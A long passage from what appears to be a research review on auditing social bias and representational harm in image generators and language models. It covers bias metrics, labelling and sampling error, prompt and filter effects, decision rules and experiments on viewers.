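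Evidence of validity also applies only to the context it came from. Wallach and colleagues want auditors to recheck an instrument's validity whenever they put it to a new use, and to demand stronger evidence when the stakes are high. They admit there is no definitive answer to how much evidence is enough.

### Bias scores and behaviour in language models

The best-known tests of predictive validity come from research on text. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, studied a popular score called WEAT. It measures associations in word embeddings, such as whether male words lie closer to words about careers and female words closer to words about family. Its inventors wanted to show that embeddings reproduce associations that psychologists had found in people. Other researchers later used it to predict whether a system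 would be biased in use, without testing whether those predictions were accurate.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues trained embeddings, deliberately increased or reduced their bias, and built two kinds of application on each version, one that works out whom a pronoun refers to and one that detects hate speech. Across hundreds of trained models, the embeddings' bias score had a moderately high correlation with bias in the application under a handful of conditions, but in most conditions the correlation was absent or negative. They warned that relying on such scores could give researchers a false sense of security about their progress.

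Later work qualified this result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists chosen so that the score and the application test covered the same bias. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns but still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took a different score that had correlated strongly with bias in applications and recalculated it on a separate set of sentences. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). It seems that a bias score can predict behaviour when the test closely resembles the use, but can fail to when the two differ.

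Lum and colleagues compared three abstract bias tests, such as asking which of two people a pronoun refers to, with three more realistic tasks on seven language models from 2023. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three abstract tests. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and formula for measuring bias, while picking a size at random would have identified the least biased model in about three. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a good result on bedtime stories did not reliably predict a good result on the language exercises.

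The realistic tasks still tested only outputs. Lum and colleagues thought that stereotyped stories might influence which jobs children think are open to them, but they did not test the stories on children. Their study therefore examines whether results from artificial tests carry over to realistic outputs, and leaves open whether those outputs cause harm.

The tests themselves also give conflicting results. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, showed that widely used methods rank the same models differently. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) held the definitions of bias constant, changed only the type of test, and found significantly different results. It also fairly objects to judging models only by specific uses, because a test designed for one company's product is a poor way to compare many models.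 Someone who has to choose a model before knowing its use needs a general test, even an imperfect one.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) examined models' decisions as well as their associations. The study tested eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, using surnames that signal social class in Chile. In one part, each model was given only a surname and divided 100 points of probability among schools or universities of different status. In the other, it scored candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, whose records were identical except for the name.

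Seven of the eight models clearly associated elite surnames with high status. For Gemini, the gap between elite and common surnames was 62 points, but it scored candidates almost the same whichever surname they had. Across the models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20. With only eight models, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study can't exclude a strong relationship. The finding for individual models such as Gemini is much firmer. However, the candidates' records contained plenty of relevant evidence, and a model might rely more on a surname if it had little other information.

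### What carries over to images

These results support testing the connection between a bias score and an outcome instead of assuming it, but they do not show how strong that connection is for image generators. People look directly at the pictures a generator makes, whereas embeddings are internal to a program, so an output audit starts closer to the use than WEAT does. An auditor who tests the prompts that a leaflet's designers use could probably predict fairly well what pictures they will get.

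The effect of those pictures could be weaker or stronger than the text studies suggest. In Abdullah X's study, the language model both contained the association and produced the decision. With a picture, a viewer makes the decision, and viewers have other beliefs and sources of information. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people remember images better than text, which may make some harmful content worse in visual form. Rauh and colleagues reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023 and found that most covered only text and looked at outputs in isolation. The correlation studies on text are therefore a reason for caution about image metrics, but they can't replace research on viewers.

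### Harm in the image itself

All of this assumes that there is a later outcome to forecast, which many researchers reject for representational harm. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and advised researchers to "treat representational harms as harmful in their own right". Some of the papers mentioned an immediate harm such as stereotyping alongside a more distant one, typically unfair screening of job applications, and many of these used the distant harm to justify the research without measuring it. Of the 146 papers, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive and only four proposed a technique that addressed it.

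For Blodgett and colleagues, stereotyping needs no such justification. They argue that language helps maintain social hierarchies, because labels and images mark out groups and rank them. As one example, they cite verbal and visual stereotypes of Black women in literature, news and television, which have long been used to justify oppressing them. On this view, a system that produces more such images contributes to the oppression, whether or not anyone can trace a particular decision to a particular picture.

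Katzman and colleagues give the most persuasive examples. Google Photos once tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". Neither the word nor the picture is offensive alone, but together they continue a long history of dehumanising comparisons. Other systems might tag a religious group's wedding clothes "costume", or fail to apply the tag "person" to people who wear hijabs. Katzman and colleagues classify these as harms to a group's standing in society, which affect all its members. If an experiment found that people who saw the "gorillas" tag thought no worse of Black people afterwards, few would conclude that the tag had been harmless.

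Finding little change in viewers may also fail to show that images are harmless, because the stereotype may already be widespread. If nearly everyone already expects a software developer to be a man, another hundred pictures of men can hardly strengthen that expectation. A rule that counted only measurable changes would therefore be least likely to classify images as harmful when they repeat the most entrenched stereotypes.

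Corvi and colleagues go further, with a theory of language that separates what someone does in speaking from the effects of what they say. Calling someone stupid is an insult even if they laugh it off. Corvi and colleagues class stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts of this kind. They hold that the resulting harm, the entrenchment of a social hierarchy, occurs as soon as the system generates the output. Changes in people's beliefs may follow immediately or later. They developed the theory for text and say it would need some adaptation for other cases.

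Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, also object to requiring evidence of changed behaviour, but take a more moderate position. They write that changes in behaviour are "only diagnostic of representational harms, not constitutive of them", and locate the harm in a change in what people think or feel. They imagine someone who receives a loan but learns that an algorithm classified them as a credit risk. This person has lost no money, but may come to think less of themselves. Chien and Danks suggest measuring such harms with established psychological questionnaires, for example on stress or social anxiety. An auditor who follows them doesn't need evidence of lost jobs, but still has to find a change in someone's thoughts or feelings.

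### Whether such a harm can still be a hypothesis

A defender of harm hypotheses can reply that a hypothesis can be about what an image conveys, to whom and in what setting, rather than about its later effects. The measurement framework allows this, since Wallach and colleagues accept definitions based on the observable things that make up a concept as well as on those it causes. Their measure of demeaning text counts patterns in the text and does not track what readers did next.

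For example, an auditor might hypothesize that a model's pictures for a leaflet about disability benefits present wheelchair users as objects of pity, as judged by readers who use wheelchairs. This could turn out to be false, since the pictures might show people at work or with friends, or most wheelchair users might see no pity in them. To test the hypothesis, the auditor needs to examine the images carefully and choose the readers well, but doesn't need evidence that anyone's attitudes changed.

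The critics' own examples support the emphasis on setting. Katzman and colleagues note that developers of a tagging system for social media might remove some tags to avoid demeaning people, while developers of one for blind users might decide that leaving groups undescribed is worse. Chien and Danks argue that a negative association isn't always wrong. In their example, a system that rates less educated people as less creditworthy may accurately describe the economy, and officials could use this to design better support.

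The reply mostly succeeds, but it leaves open whose reading counts. If the auditor asks a general sample of the public, people outside the depicted group may outvote the few who recognise an insult. Wallach and colleagues compare possible labellers for demeaning text: sociolinguists, who know the patterns; members of the groups, who have experience of them; and crowdworkers, who are cheap but need more training. Members of a group will also disagree with each other. An auditor should decide who will judge the images before seeing the results, and publish the disagreement along with the average.

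A second difficulty is that a claim of harm is partly a value judgement. A survey could establish that wheelchair users find a picture pitying, but not that it is wrong to portray people that way. Similarly, no count could establish how many female developers a set of pictures needs to give women due recognition. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to explain what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to be open about their moral reasoning. Explaining why requires an argument instead of a test. The principle that Luna and colleagues adopt, "We treat harms as hypotheses", is therefore slightly too strong. Auditors can test what an image shows and how people read it, but they have to defend the standard they use to call it harmful.

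The claim that entrenchment happens when a system generates an output is harder to turn into a hypothesis. If it is true by definition, no observation could count against it. It would also apply to a picture that the user deletes unseen, and it is hard to see how such a picture could strengthen a hierarchy. It seems more plausible that a picture can be demeaning as soon as it exists but can strengthen a hierarchy only if people see it.

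The objection also fits individual images better than proportions. A sexualised picture of a female doctor is visibly demeaning. A user who asks for one picture of a software developer and gets a man has seen nothing demeaning, because the imbalance exists only across many outputs. Corvi and colleagues say that their account concerns particular outputs, not distributions. Katzman and colleagues count differences in distribution as possible evidence, since these can portray groups differently. But somebody has to encounter the distribution, such as a pupil whose worksheets contain the model's pictures all year or an editor who looks through a hundred of them. An auditor who calls a gap of 18.3 percentage points a harm in itself still has to identify who encounters the pattern and explain what it conveys to them.

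The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. An experiment that finds no change in viewers is evidence against a hypothesis of pragmatic harm, but it barely affects the claim that an image is demeaning. If an auditor shows that an image is demeaning, they have not yet shown that it causes anyone to lose a job.

### The burden of proof

Auditors usually have to advise on what to do before the evidence is complete. They can raise a false alarm by reporting a harm that doesn't exist, or they can miss one that does. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues give an example from hate-speech detection, where a false alarm censors an innocent post and a miss lets abuse through. Different people suffer in each case, so choosing which mistake to risk is partly a moral decision.

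Waiting for proof of harm favours those who benefit from the current system. While researchers collect evidence, the model keeps producing pictures, and the people depicted bear the risk without having agreed to it. Collecting that evidence may take a long time because small effects are hard to detect. Chien and Danks point out that a tiny effect on each person's likelihood of applying for a job may add up to a serious effect across a group.

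Suppose a careers leaflet reaches 200,000 girls and reduces the share who choose computing from 10% to 9.5%, which means 1,000 fewer girls choose it. An experiment would need about 55,000 girls in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A study of a few hundred would most likely find no significant difference, and the publisher might announce that the leaflet had no effect.

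Failing to find evidence of harm therefore does not show that a system is safe. To show that an effect is negligible, an auditor has to test for that directly, starting from the smallest effect of interest. Abdullah X set this at 0.10 standard deviations before running the study and used an equivalence test, which supports a finding of negligible effect only if the data exclude effects larger than that limit in both directions. Seven of the eight models had no statistically significant preference between elite and common surnames, but only five passed the equivalence test. The results for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano were too imprecise to tell whether any preference was negligible.

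The limit has to suit the use. For the girls in the leaflet example, 0.10 standard deviations is about 3 percentage points. An auditor who borrowed that limit could clear a leaflet that turned 6,000 girls away from computing. A limit based on the number of people exposed would be much stricter, and might be impossible to test with any affordable experiment. The auditor would then have to conclude that nobody knows whether the leaflet is safe.

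A model with a low bias score can also cause harm. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues concluded that current tests underestimate harm. Of the 90 tests they reviewed, 68% examined only the underlying language model and no application, and 22% did not make clear how a good model would behave. Many others assumed that a model is fair if it treats every group the same. But people tend to remember information that confirms what they already believe, so equal numbers of unflattering outputs about two groups may do more damage to the group that already has a bad reputation.

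Acting on every deviation also has drawbacks. Katzman and colleagues describe how the blogging site Tumblr removed posts from queer communities when it banned adult content. They also warn that forcing the tags for different groups into the same distribution can erase real differences in people's experience. Wallach and colleagues similarly warn that filters for demeaning text might block members of a group who want help writing about their own lives. Gemini's diversified historical scenes are the best-known example of these drawbacks among image generators.

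Decision theory offers a way to compare the two risks. Suppose that a remedy costs *C* whether or not the harm is real, that the harm would cost *L*, and that the remedy would prevent it. If *p* is the probability that the harm is real, acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

A publisher who can swap a few pictures before printing has a very low *C*. If the harm would be fifty times as bad as having to make the swap, a 2% probability of harm is enough to justify it. The company behind the model might have to retrain it and risk new errors for every customer. If that would be half as bad as the harm, the company would need a probability above 50%. The same weak evidence can therefore justify action by the publisher but not by the company.

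The formula doesn't settle the dispute, because there is no agreed way to value the harm of an insult, and the formula adds up losses without regard to who bears them. A group that would bear the harm can reasonably ask for a lower threshold than a company that would pay for the remedy. Rauh and colleagues note that evaluation is never neutral, since someone has to decide which risks to examine and what counts as safe enough. If the company alone makes those decisions, it also decides how much risk other people will bear.

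Auditors can reduce the conflict by using different measurements for different purposes. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, used several techniques for each harm. Some were deliberately over-inclusive and gave only an upper limit, which showed where to look more closely, while others were narrower and easier to take at face value. A gender proportion suits the first role because it is easy to calculate and a large gap is a good reason to inspect the pictures, talk to the people depicted or test viewers. It is an equally poor basis for declaring that a generator has harmed someone or that it is safe.

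The evidence required before release should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be undone. A wrongful arrest is hard to undo, so the supplier of a police-sketch generator should have to show that detectives can use it safely before they start. A games studio can replace a character after a complaint, so it could reasonably release the game after a light check. A plainly demeaning picture can be removed without first running an experiment on viewers, because little is lost by removing it and the objection to it doesn't depend on how viewers later behave.

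## Output audits and the stability of their results

An output audit is usually the cheapest way to start testing a harm hypothesis, because the auditor needs only a generator, a list of prompts and some labelling software. But two auditors can test the same model and get different results, partly for reasons unrelated to how they define harm.

### One procedure for each family of metrics

The most common metrics use predicted gender and compare the share of women with a reference for each occupation. To get one number for the whole model, the auditor can average the sizes of the gaps:

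mean absolute deviation = (1 ÷ K) × Σ |pₖ − rₖ|

K is the number of occupations, pₖ is the share of women in the images for occupation k, and rₖ is the reference share. If a model draws 100% of nurses, 40% of lawyers and 10% of mechanics as women, and the reference share is 50% for each, the gaps are 50, 10 and 40 percentage points and the average is about 33. Like the neutrality score of Lum and colleagues, this average doesn't show the direction of the gaps, so the auditor has to report the direction separately.

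Metrics of embedding similarity can work without a gender label on each generated image. A program such as CLIP turns images and words into lists of numbers, and the auditor measures how alike two lists are by the cosine of the angle between them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a simple version, which takes the average similarity between a word such as "doctor" and pictures of men and subtracts the average for pictures of women. It also describes an association test, iEAT, that compares images with images. For a picture w, a set A of pictures of men and a set B of pictures of women, the auditor calculates

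s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b).

The auditor does this for generated engineers and generated nurses, subtracts the nurses' average from the engineers', and divides by the standard deviation of all the values. A large positive result means the engineers look more like the pictures of men than the nurses do. This test can pick up clothing and setting as well as faces. But CLIP learned its own associations from the internet, so the auditor can't easily tell whether a result comes from the generator or from CLIP.

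One downstream task checks whether the images follow the prompt equally well for both genders. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) used prompts for 83 occupations, some of which asked for "a man" or "a woman", and a second program judged whether each person looked male or female. The difference in prompt adherence is

|m(women) − m(men)|,

where m is the share of images that show the wrong gender. If a model draws a man for 12 of 100 requests for a female surgeon, and a woman for 2 of 100 requests for a male surgeon, the difference is 10 points. The auditor needs no labour statistics for this, because the prompt specifies the right answer.

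Unsafe-image flags are another downstream task. A filter scores each image for sexual or violent content, and the auditor compares how often it flags men and women. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, also took the prompt into account, since a user who asks for nudity is not surprised to get it. They counted a case only when

harm score of the image > harm score of the prompt + τ.

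They left the choice of the threshold τ to whoever is responsible for the product. Their images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is very old, so the method is more useful today than the results.

### What recent audits found

Recent audits still find strong gender skews, though not always towards men. In *BAFIS* (2026), an audit of occupations, most models produced more images of men, DALL-E 3 came close to an equal split, and FLUX.1-dev produced more images of women. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), Hammad and Sowah found that two versions of Stable Diffusion produced more images of men, Meta's Emu was more balanced, and DALL-E produced more images of women. Their DALL-E example for "a data scientist" shows only women.

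Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, asked whether such skews depend on the scene. They wrote 1,656 prompts for 92 occupations. Some gave only the occupation, some added a fitting place and activity, and some added unrelated ones, such as a doctor exercising in a park. Four generators (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) each made ten images per prompt, 66,240 in all. Changing the scene hardly affected gender in the clearest cases. Depending on the generator, 94% to 100% of mechanics were men and 98% to 100% of dancers were women across all three kinds of prompt.

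Kolli and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate persistence, so other occupations may vary more. They also report that 93.3% of the links between an occupation and a visual feature were stable when they reworded the prompts. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because they counted a link as stable if a statistical test found no significant change. The average feature appeared in only about 1% of images, so such a test would miss most changes.

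Their summary score also depends on whether occupations are pooled before scoring. The score is 0 when a feature such as gender is evenly spread and 1 when every image is the same. When Kolli and colleagues pooled all the occupations first, the average score rose from 0.452 without a scene to 0.499 in unrelated scenes. When they scored each occupation separately and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694. The two results are compatible because the pooled score also reflects differences between occupations. For example, if a set has equal numbers of nurses and mechanics, and every nurse is a woman and every mechanic is a man, each occupation scores 1 for gender but the pooled set scores 0. Unrelated scenes seem to make occupations look more alike without making the images within each occupation more uniform on average.

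In the largest recent audit of skin tone, *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) generated about 2,500 portraits with three commercial generators. Each prompt described a government ID photo of a person in one of 210 occupations, either "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". Half of the prompts also specified a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then rated each face on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

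| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 (1.41 to 1.67) |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 (1.48 to 1.72) |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.95) |

Across the three generators, 96% of the high-income portraits fell in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69% of the low-income ones. The stricter prompts produced somewhat smaller income effects, but the reduction was not statistically significant for any generator.

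Maurya and colleagues compared two sets of prompts that differed only in one word, so they didn't have to settle on a reference distribution, such as what share of accountants should have dark skin. Each generator made only one image per prompt, so the audit estimates the average effect well but gives almost no information about any single occupation. The audit also used prompts that few users would write, and newer generators have since appeared.

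### Labelling errors

Suppose that labelling software labels 18% of a set of software developers as women. Suppose also that it is right about 90% of the women and 90% of the men, as judged by careful human labellers. Some of the "women" are then mislabelled men. If p is the share of women that the human labellers would report, s is the software's accuracy on women and t is its accuracy on men, then

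observed share = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p),

and so

p = (observed share + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1) = (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10.

The corrected share is 10%, which is 10.3 points below the American workforce figure of 20.3%. The raw share was 2.3 points below it. An auditor who accepts gaps of up to 5 points would pass the model on the raw labels and fail it after the correction. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 images, the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from about 1% to 19%, even if the auditor knows the error rates exactly.

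If software misclassifies men and women at the same rate, its results shift towards an even split, so a strong skew looks milder. Unequal error rates can exaggerate a skew or create a false one. For example, software that correctly classifies 98% of men but only 80% of women would report 41% women in a set that is half women.

An auditor needs error rates for the kind of images being audited, and these are often missing. Kolli and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86% to 92% for their software, but this was across many visual features and on images whose prompts explicitly stated the feature. They then had three people label 1,200 images from the main study, and the software agreed with their labels 83% of the time.

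In the skin-tone audit, GPT-5 mini was off by an average of 0.93 steps on photographs of real people, compared with 1.46 for sixty volunteers. Random errors as large as GPT-5 mini's would mostly cancel out over hundreds of portraits, but a systematic error would remain. For example, if GPT-5 mini rated skin as lighter when the clothes looked expensive, that alone would create part of the income effect. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the labels on generated faces.

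Some images lack the visible cues a labeller needs. When Jaiswal and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "a doctor performing surgery in a hospital", it scored only 0.06 on their combined bias measure, where 1 is the most biased. They attribute the low score to surgical masks and gowns, which hide the signs of gender, and describe this as a way to reduce bias. It may reduce bias for a viewer who can't see whether the surgeon is a man, but the score doesn't predict what the model will draw when a prompt asks for a doctor without a mask.

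### Sampling errors

If a model draws men and women equally often, the measured share of women in 100 images will usually fall within 10 percentage points of 50%. Gupta and Brown had 100 images for each occupation and model, so small differences between models on a single occupation could easily be due to chance. Jaiswal and colleagues had only 15 images per prompt from Gemini, which widens the margin to about 25 points either way.

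Averaging over many occupations does not remove the deviation caused by chance, because the mean absolute deviation ignores direction, so chance gaps in opposite directions can't cancel. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used ten images per occupation. At that sample size, a model equally likely to depict a man or a woman would have an expected deviation of 12.3 points from an equal split, however many occupations the audit included. With 100 images per occupation, it would be 4.0 points. Auditors comparing two models should therefore use the same number of images per occupation for both, or the model with fewer images will look more biased.

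Small chance differences can also change stability scores a lot. Kolli and colleagues divide the percentage of images with a feature by 1 plus the range of that percentage across the three kinds of prompt, in percentage points. Three of their generators drew every dancer as a woman and scored 100. FLUX.1 drew 98% as women but scored about 20 because its range was 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

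### Prompt wording and settings

Near-synonyms can give opposite results. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) audited Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found women in about 60% of the pictures of people "jogging" and men in about 80% of the pictures of people "running". *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues) tested whether a multilingual generator gives similar results in every language and found that it doesn't. An audit that uses English prompts is therefore weak evidence about pictures generated from German prompts for a textbook.

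These findings fit the stable results in *ContextBias*. If a model draws nearly every mechanic as a man, a change of wording would have to shift the results a lot to change the verdict. Wording probably matters most for occupations near the auditor's threshold, where the verdict is also hardest to predict.

Anyone who runs an open model also has to choose a guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture. Models of this type, called diffusion models, start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step the model makes one prediction of the noise with the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

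prediction used = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

When the guidance scale, w, is 0, the model ignores the prompt. At 1 it uses the prompted prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. Higher values make the picture follow the prompt more closely but can reduce variety, including in who appears. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a bias correction that works at one scale may not work at another. An audit at the default scale therefore covers only users who keep that setting.

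### Refusals and the served product

Before releasing a model to the public, companies usually add software that may rewrite a prompt, refuse it or block the finished picture. Hammad and Sowah noticed during their experiment that OpenAI was changing their prompts before DALL-E received them, and suggest that this explains why DALL-E favoured women. *BAFIS* offers prompt revision as a possible reason why DALL-E 3's pictures for German prompts closely matched the English versions of those prompts.

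One of the two audits found DALL-E almost balanced, while the other found a skew towards women. They used different prompts and methods, and OpenAI could have changed its prompt rewriting between them, so the results don't show which was right. Both describe the product as OpenAI served it at the time, and a business that used the underlying model without the rewriting might get quite different pictures. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, allowed for changes over time by collecting their 1,344 images from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion on two dates.

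Refusals cause a different problem, because auditors often drop them as missing data. Suppose a product refuses 30 of 100 requests for pictures of gay couples and 2 of 100 for straight couples, and every picture it delivers is fine. An audit of the pictures would find no difference, although the product turned away one group of users fifteen times as often. Smith and colleagues mention a real case in which a generator answered "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" with a warning about its content policy.

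Filters can also change the gender ratio. If a model generates equal numbers of images of men and women, and a filter for sexual content blocks 20% of the images of women and 4% of the images of men, then women make up about 45% of the images that users receive. The auditor should count refusals and blocked images separately for each group, and say whether the reported percentages include them.

### Opposite verdicts on one model

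*Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) shows most clearly how much an auditor's choices matter, though it audits text rather than images. It reports a controlled audit of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. The prompts described a Christian or Muslim man or woman who worked as a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher, and asked for four kinds of text. With five wordings of each, two randomness settings and five repeats, this gave 3,200 answers. A program then searched the answers for words such as "submissive", "aggressive" and "quiet".

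| Kind of text | Share of answers with a listed word, lowest to highest of the four groups |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 0.5% to 6.5% |
| Story | 13.5% to 23% |
| Account of a workplace incident | 1.5% to 13% |
| Personnel memo | 0.5% to 4% |

An auditor who flags any group above 5% would flag all four groups when asking for stories and none when asking for memos. The groups look much more alike when the results are averaged over all four kinds of text. According to a figure caption in the paper, no gap between groups exceeds 5 points, but in the detailed results the gap is 6.0 points for the use of titles such as "Mrs" and 5.1 points for the listed words.

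The verdict on stories is more secure than the verdict on memos. Each percentage comes from 200 answers. Even the lowest figure for stories is well above the 5% limit, but the 4% for Muslim men in memos has a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%, so the memo auditor could not rule out a breach. The word list also explains part of the contrast. Stories ran to about 130 words and memos to roughly 100, and a storyteller has more reason to write "quiet" or "emotional", whoever the character is. As Vladimirova and colleagues point out, such differences reflect what each prompt asks for. The experiment shows that the kind of prompt can decide the verdict, but not how often this happens with image generators.

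To make audits comparable, Vladimirova and colleagues propose a Fairness Card, a standard form that would accompany a model, a product or a paper that claims better fairness. It has eight required fields:

- the model and version, and how the served product differs from it
- the intended users and uses
- the harms the audit covers, and from whose perspective
- the groups and combinations of groups
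- the prompts, number of samples, settings and treatment of refusals
- the metrics, labelling tools and pass or fail thresholds
- any corrections for bias and their side effects
- plans for monitoring after release

For image generators, the auditor should also publish the prompts, the random starting points, the labelling instructions and a small grid of pictures. Academic papers could use a shorter card.

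The THUMB cards of Luna and colleagues lack a threshold field, but they do more to explain why a given use calls for a given test, so an auditor could sensibly fill in both kinds of card. Vladimirova and colleagues accept that companies could still pick flattering prompts and that a card doesn't settle which harms matter. But a reader who can see that an auditor tested only memos can ask for tests on stories as well.

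### A rule that allows for "inconclusive"

An audit that can only pass or fail a model has to give a verdict even when the data don't support one. Rahman and colleagues propose a rule with three outcomes. The auditor first fixes a reference and a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable gap. The next step is to measure the gap at each setting, take the largest, and add and subtract a margin for sampling error. The outcome depends on where this interval falls:

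- **Criterion supported:** the whole interval is at or below δ.
- **Violation detected:** the whole interval is above δ.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes values on both sides of δ.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a mathematical result that holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1:

ε = √(ln(2K ÷ α) ÷ 2N).

N is the number of images per setting, K is the number of settings, and α is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true gap. For 100 images, one setting and 95% confidence,

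ε = √(ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 200) = √(3.689 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.136,

or about 14 percentage points either way. If the auditor tests eight settings instead of one, the margin grows to about 17 points.

With a tolerance of 10 points, 100 images can never support the criterion, because the interval extends to 13.6 points even if the measured gap is zero. The auditor would need at least 185 images, or about 740 if the measured gap is 5 points.

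Sim and colleagues generated 100 images of software developers, two of which were labelled "woman", and the rule's result for them depends on the benchmark. Against an equal split, the gap is 48 points and the interval starts at 34, so the auditor detects a violation. Against the workforce share of 20.3%, the gap is 18.3 points and the interval runs from 4.7 to 31.9, which is inconclusive. But Hoeffding's margin is conservative, especially for shares near 0% or 100%. An exact calculation for two women in 100 puts the model's true share between 0.2% and 7.0%, at least 13 points below the workforce share, which would be a violation. Six of the images had no label, and if all six had shown women, even the exact method would be inconclusive.

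Rahman and colleagues tried the rule on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without a bias correction called StayFair. They used a tolerance of 0.10 around an equal split and a confidence level of 90%.

| Prompt | Standard model | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37 to 0.47, violation | 0.16 to 0.26, violation |
| Librarian | 0.41 to 0.51, violation | 0.34 to 0.44, violation |
| Scientist | 0.07 to 0.17, inconclusive | 0.04 to 0.14, inconclusive |

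StayFair roughly halved the gap for lawyers without changing the verdict, so an auditor should publish the interval as well as the verdict. The model dates from 2022, and the results mainly illustrate the method.

These verdicts also depend on a second, faster model, which Rahman and colleagues trained to predict how masculine CLIP would rate each picture without generating the picture. This cut the time per sample from 5.0 seconds to 0.26. The intervals cover sampling error in the predictions but not errors by the faster model. For the scientist prompt, the distance between its predicted scores and the real ones reached 0.093 at one setting, nearly as large as the tolerance. An average score near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because CLIP could be rating half the scientists as men or giving all of them middling scores because their gender is unclear. The prompt asked for goggles, which may have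 hidden their faces.

### Which harm hypotheses an output audit can test

An output audit can establish that a particular version of a generator produces a pattern for stated prompts and settings on a stated date. That is enough to test the first part of many harm hypotheses. For example, the careers leaflet might put girls off computing because its pictures show hardly any women. If an audit of the designers' own prompts indicates a nearly equal split between men and women, and the designers don't then discard the women, the hypothesis fails for this leaflet and nobody needs to run an experiment on readers. If 97% of the people pictured are men, an experiment is worth running.

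In the skin-tone audit, Gemini drew all of its roughly 420 high-income portraits in the lighter half of the scale. A bank that illustrates its advertisements with Gemini therefore has good reason to test whether customers with dark skin feel that the bank is not for them, though the audit contains no evidence about how they feel.

An output audit is almost enough to test some quality-of-service hypotheses, such as that a generator often draws men when users ask for women.

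A balanced gender count can't rule out hypotheses about how people are portrayed, and rare demeaning images are even harder to rule out. If an auditor checks 300 images and finds nothing demeaning, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a service that makes a million images a day would produce 10,000 demeaning ones.

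## Experiments on people who see the images

An output audit covers only the pictures. To find out whether the pictures change the people who see them, researchers have to show them to people, ideally in a randomised experiment. A computer randomly assigns each volunteer to see, for example, ten male engineers or five male and five female engineers, and everyone then takes the same test. Because only chance decides who sees which pictures, a difference between the two groups' answers that is too large to be luck must come from the pictures.

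An experiment on viewers can test for pragmatic harm, which is a change in how they think of or treat a group, or for experiential harm, which is the distress they report. Either can occur without the other. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced this distinction.

Many of these studies report their results as Cohen's d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation.

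The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If d is 0.2, about 58% of people in the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average.

### Automatic associations

Sim and colleagues ran three studies with 1,881 American adults, who believed they were evaluating a prototype image generator. Participants chose prompts from a menu, saw four pictures for each, and said how many looked like real photographs. Stable Diffusion XL generated the pictures, but the researchers controlled how many men and women appeared. Twelve prompts named occupations, half associated with men, such as physicist, and half with women, such as nurse. Six other prompts produced pictures of things like birds and books, and a comparison group saw only those.

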